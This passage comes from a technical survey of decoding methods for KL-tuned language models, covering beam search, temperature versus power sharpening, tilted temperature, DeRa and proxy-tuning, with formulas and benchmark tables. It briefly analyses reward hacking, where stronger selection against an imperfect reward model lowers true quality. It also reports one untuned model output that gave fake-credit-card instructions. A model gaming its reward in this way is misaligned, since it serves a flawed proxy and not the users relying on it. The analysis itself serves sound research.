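This score is also the objective value of a policy that always writes y, because the KL penalty for such a policy is −β log π_ref(y|x). In the toy problem with β = 1, the search returns AC, and always writing AC scores 0.614. Sampling from the optimal policy scores 1.240, and even the reference policy scores 1. The search therefore does not optimise the objective that the model was trained on. A user who wants one good answer may still prefer it, since AC has a reward of 2 and sampling averages 1.46.

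Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2024 with beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step and extends them all. They used Pythia-2.8B summarisation models that they had trained with DPO at three values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with the human-preferred ones for 256 held-out prompts. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam, about as much as value-guided search had in Controlled Decoding. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

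The early gain in win rate does not show that the model had not reached its optimum, because win rate ignores the KL penalty. The growth in length is more surprising, because every extra token adds a negative log-probability and an exact likelihood search should therefore tend to favour short responses. One possible explanation is that beam-search software often divides the total log-probability by the length, which would weaken this tendency. Another is that the tuned model may have learned to overrate long summaries.

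Rafailov and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, that tuning over-optimises the learned reward. Search is especially vulnerable to this. Suppose a tuned model gives each of 900 good summaries a probability of 0.1% and one rambling summary 0.3%. Sampling produces the rambling summary three times in a thousand, while a perfect likelihood search produces it every time. A narrow beam may miss it, which would explain why a moderate search helps and a wider one hurts.

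The same rise and fall occurs in best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, as selection becomes stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. They call this theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, although it also allows the true reward to rise steadily. The theorem covers best-of-n and tilted distributions under a technical condition, but not beam search. If beam search behaves similarly, the number of beams needs tuning against human judgements or another trusted measure, not the model's own likelihood.

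### Temperature and sharpening

A milder way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature. The sampler raises each next-token probability to a power α above 1 and renormalises at every prefix, where α is 1 divided by the temperature. One might expect this to give each response a probability proportional to p(y|x)^α, where p is the model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove that the two distributions differ. Multiplying the token probabilities gives

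p_temp(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / (Z_{s_1} · … · Z_{s_T}), with Z_s = Σ_a p(a|s)^α

By the path-normaliser test, token-level temperature matches the sharpened distribution only if the product of the Z_s is the same for every response. Z_s is 1 where the model is certain of the next token and smaller where it is not, so token-level temperature gives too much weight to responses that pass through uncertain prefixes.

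Karan and Du illustrate this with two-token responses. The probabilities they print add up to 0.9, so the table rescales them to 1.

| Response | Model | Sharpened, α = 2 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.444 | 0.561 | 0.390 |
| ba | 0.278 | 0.219 | 0.305 |
| bb | 0.278 | 0.219 | 0.305 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely response less likely. The model gives b the highest probability as the first token, and the lower temperature raises that probability further, even though the probability after b is split between two responses.

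Sharpening is a KL-regularised problem. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, take the model p as the reference and use β(α − 1) log p(y|x) as the reward. The tilted distribution is then proportional to p(y|x)^α, and the soft value of a prefix s is β times the log of the sum of p(completion|s)^α over its completions. Low-temperature sampling leaves out this soft value, which in the example with β = 1 is 0 after a and −0.693 after b.

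Sharpening a tuned model at its optimum gives a distribution proportional to π_ref(y|x)^α exp(αR(x, y)/β). This differs from lowering β because it sharpens the reference as well as the reward. Among responses with equal rewards, lowering β keeps the reference's proportions, but sharpening with α = 2 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the response that a perfect likelihood search would return.

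### Does accurate sharpening help?

Karan and Du designed a sampler for the sharpened distribution that builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version. The acceptance rule is chosen so that, after enough repetitions, the samples would follow the sharpened distribution. With ten repetitions per block, the sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du set α to 4 and tested models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning for the task. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

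| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's sampler | After GRPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Without any training or reward, the sampler came close to GRPO on the two Qwen models. It did better than GRPO with all three models on HumanEval, a programming test, although GRPO had trained the models on mathematics and left Phi worse at programming than before. But low temperature alone accounted for 63–77% of the sampler's gain on MATH500.

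Talwar and colleagues doubt that the rest comes from sampling the sharpened distribution accurately. They find that with α = 4, Karan and Du's sampler accepts almost any rewrite with a higher likelihood and rejects most others, so it moves towards likely text without exploring. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) instead estimates the missing soft value from sampled continuations. Talwar and colleagues object that the most likely continuation dominates the estimate, because the likelihoods of long texts differ enormously.

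Power-SMC reweights low-temperature drafts using sequential Monte Carlo. In a test, 64 drafts were equivalent to only about 8 equally weighted ones after 64 tokens. A much simpler procedure that generates 16 drafts and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them did nearly as well.

Talwar and colleagues tested the sharpened distribution itself as a target by training models towards it with reinforcement learning, a method they call Power-RLOO. The table gives MATH500 accuracy at α = 4.

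| Model | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Keeping the likeliest drafts | Power-RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 70.6% | 70.0% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 41.7% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 43.6% |

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Power-RLOO scored 41.0% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while no other method exceeded 36.5%. It gained nothing with Phi, so the benefit of matching the target more closely depends on the model. The training loss equals the KL from the target minus an unknown constant, so it can show which of two models is closer to the target but not how close either one is.

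The base model collapsed into writing extremely short responses, which the sharpened distribution favours. Suppose a model spreads its full solutions evenly over e^50 texts, each with probability e^−50. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power gives the full solutions a total weight of e^−150. A single short reply that the model writes once in a million attempts has a weight of about e^−55, so it outweighs all the full solutions together. Samplers whose output stays far from the sharpened distribution avoid this problem.

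Sharpening does not always reduce variety. With α = 1.5, Power-RLOO raised the chance that at least one of many attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was correct, but stronger sharpening lowered it.

### Tilted temperature

None of this determines which temperature to use. In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) maximise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses passes a verifier, under two constraints on the sampling distribution q. The entropy of q must stay above a floor, which preserves variety, and its cross-entropy against the model p must stay below a ceiling, which keeps the text plausible.

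Let U(y) be the verifier's score for a response, and let b and c be the weights that enforce the entropy and cross-entropy constraints. The problem is then to maximise

E_{y∼q}[U(y)] + b · H(q) − c · E_{y∼q}[−log p(y)]

where H is entropy. The number of samples k has dropped out, because pass@k always increases with the success rate of a single sample. The KL divergence from p is cross-entropy minus entropy, so b = c = β gives the KL-regularised objective. Allowing b and c to differ adds a temperature, T = b/c:

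q*(y) ∝ p(y)^{1/T} exp(U(y)/b)

q*(a|s) ∝ (p(a|s) exp(V(s')/c))^{1/T}

V(s) = b log Σ_completions p(completion|s)^{1/T} exp(U/b)

The continuation value V satisfies a soft Bellman recursion and equals the soft value when b = c. V depends on more than the chance of success. When T is not 1, V differs between prefixes even if every response scores 0, because it still includes the correction that distinguishes sharpening from token-level temperature.

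The paper also bounds the error from leaving out this correction when q* is a power of p. Each possible next token has a value equal to the log of the sum of p(completion)^{1/T} over its completions, and δ is the difference between the largest and smallest of these values. The probability of any set of next tokens under ordinary temperature sampling then differs from its probability under q* by at most (e^δ − 1)/2. In Karan and Du's example, δ = log 2, which gives a bound of 0.5, while the actual difference is 0.17. The bounds add up along a response. With 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.01 at each, the total is about 5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

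Papagiannis and colleagues prove that q* is exactly a power of p if a response's score is a linear function of its average log-probability per token. A linear function cannot fit pass/fail scores well. If a correct and a wrong response have the same average log-probability, it must be off by at least 0.5 for one of them, and the paper's bound on the lost success rate is then at least 1.

Two practical methods were tested on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. Calibrated Temperature Decoding uses ordinary temperature sampling, with the temperature set by the entropy floor. TMAD-Gated trains a small network to predict success, looks a few tokens ahead at uncertain or structurally important positions, and uses a low temperature elsewhere. The table shows pass@5 on 64 test problems.

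| Model and test | Tuned fixed temperature | Calibrated temperature | TMAD-Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval | 46.2% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP | 36.7% | 38.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, HumanEval | 54.4% | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MBPP | 61.6% | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval | 23.3% | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B, MBPP | 26.0% | 27.3% | 30.3% |

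The calibrated temperature performs much like a tuned one, as the paper predicts. TMAD-Gated's lead on HumanEval is smaller than the variation between runs, but its lead on MBPP is clear. These results are good evidence for using information about likely success, but weaker evidence for the formula, because TMAD-Gated replaces V with an estimate of success and changes the temperature between positions.

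### Changing β without retraining

Developers usually find a suitable β by training several models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to explore other values with a single tuned model. If π* is the optimum for β, the optimum for β/λ is

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) (π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^λ

The formula is exact because raising the ratio of tuned to reference probabilities to the power λ turns exp(R/β) into exp(λR/β), and the normaliser absorbs the remaining constant factor. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference, λ = 1 gives the tuned model, and λ = 2 halves β. Normalising over all responses is infeasible, so DeRa applies the same formula to each next token, adding λ times the tuned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference's.

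The token-level version is only approximate because soft values depend on β. In the toy problem, V*(A) rises from 1.434 to 1.662 when β falls from 1 to 0.5, while V*(B) stays at 1. DeRa still uses the difference of 0.434 from β = 1, so it chooses A too rarely. The table starts from the exact optimum at β = 1.

| λ | New β | Exact probability of A | DeRa's probability of A | Loss in the objective |
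|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.530 | 0.554 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.704 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.005 |

At λ = 2, DeRa scores 1.424 on the new objective, compared with 1.351 for the original tuned model and 1.434 for the optimum, so it recovers most of the possible gain.

Liu and colleagues report that DeRa behaved very similarly to retrained models on summarisation, dialogue and the reduction of false statements. When they applied DeRa to Zephyr-7B models and asked for help making a fake credit card, the response gave instructions at λ = 0 and a firm warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10, it began to lose coherence, with words running together.

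The toy problem suggests that token-level normalisation is not the main cause of this breakdown. A more likely cause is error in the trained log-ratios, which λ multiplies. If a log-ratio is 0.3 too high, the token's weight is too high by a factor of 1.35 at λ = 1 and 20 at λ = 10. Values of λ between 0 and 1 reduce these errors.

DeRa runs two models, so it doubles the time and memory needed for generation. Averaging the models' weights instead avoids this but performs worse. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those values.

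### Transferring a small model's tuning

The log-ratio can also come from a different pair of models. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, combine a large pretrained model with the change that tuning made to a small one:

π(a|s) ∝ π_large(a|s) · π_small-tuned(a|s) / π_small(a|s)

Emulated fine-tuning, for example, adds the difference between the logits of Llama-2-chat 7B and its base model to the logits of the 70B base model. Rafailov and colleagues describe proxy-tuning with the same formula. In proxy-tuning, an exponent on the ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to its reference model's adjusts how strongly the ratio steers the other model. DeRa is the special case in which the model being steered is also the tuned model's reference.

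The formula gives the large model's tilted distribution for the small model's implicit reward when it is applied to whole responses. If it is applied token by token, it gives that distribution only when the path normaliser is constant. This holds when the large and small base models are the same, because the normaliser is then 1 at every prefix and the formula returns the tuned model. Otherwise, the small model's soft advantages are based on how well the small model would finish the response.

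Suppose a large model matches the toy problem's reference except that it writes C after A 90% of the time instead of 50%. This makes A more valuable under the large model, whose optimal policy at β = 1 chooses A with probability 0.713. The combined models choose A with probability 0.607, the same as the small tuned model. After A, the combination matches the large model's optimal policy and chooses C 98.5% of the time. The method can use the large model's next-token predictions, but it undervalues openings that only the large model can complete well.

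Mitchell and colleagues tested the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families on 256 dialogue prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum, with GPT-4 as the judge. Combining a large model's pretraining with a small model's tuning achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. The reverse combination mainly improved helpfulness. In the first combination, the small models changed the large model's choices at relatively few positions, so letting the small tuned model draft text for the combination to check made generation up to 2.5 times as fast.

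Some of these models had been tuned only by supervised fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula by noting that any tuned model is optimal for some reward. That reward need not suit a different base model, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

### Checking the approximation

Anyone who uses these token-level methods can measure how far they are from their targets. The sampler computes every normalising constant as it goes, which gives the path normaliser W(y) of each response. The intended distribution is proportional to the token-level distribution times W(y), so the KL divergence of the token-level distribution from the intended one is

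log E[W(y)] − E[log W(y)] ≈ Var(log W(y)) / 2

where the averages are over responses that the method generates for one prompt. The approximation on the right holds when the variance is small. For DeRa at λ = 2 in the toy problem, W is 1.652 for responses through A and 1.046 for responses through B. The exact formula gives a KL of 0.020, and multiplying it by the new β of 0.5 gives the loss of 0.010 in the table.

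Here too, the KL grows with response length. If each token contributes an independent variation of 0.01 to log W, the KL over 1,000 tokens is about 0.05, and the method approximates its target well. With a variation of 0.05 per token, the KL is about 1.25. Sample estimates also become unreliable in that range, because a few responses with a large W dominate the average.

Low temperature at α = 4 is clearly in the unreliable range. Power-SMC weights its drafts by their path normalisers. If the logarithms of these weights are roughly normally distributed, a fall from 64 to 8 effective drafts after only 64 tokens corresponds to a KL of about 1. Low temperature still accounts for most of the gain in accuracy on MATH500, so a poor approximation can be good enough for getting correct answers. A close match matters more when the output must represent a particular target, as when developers use DeRa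 to decide which β to train with.
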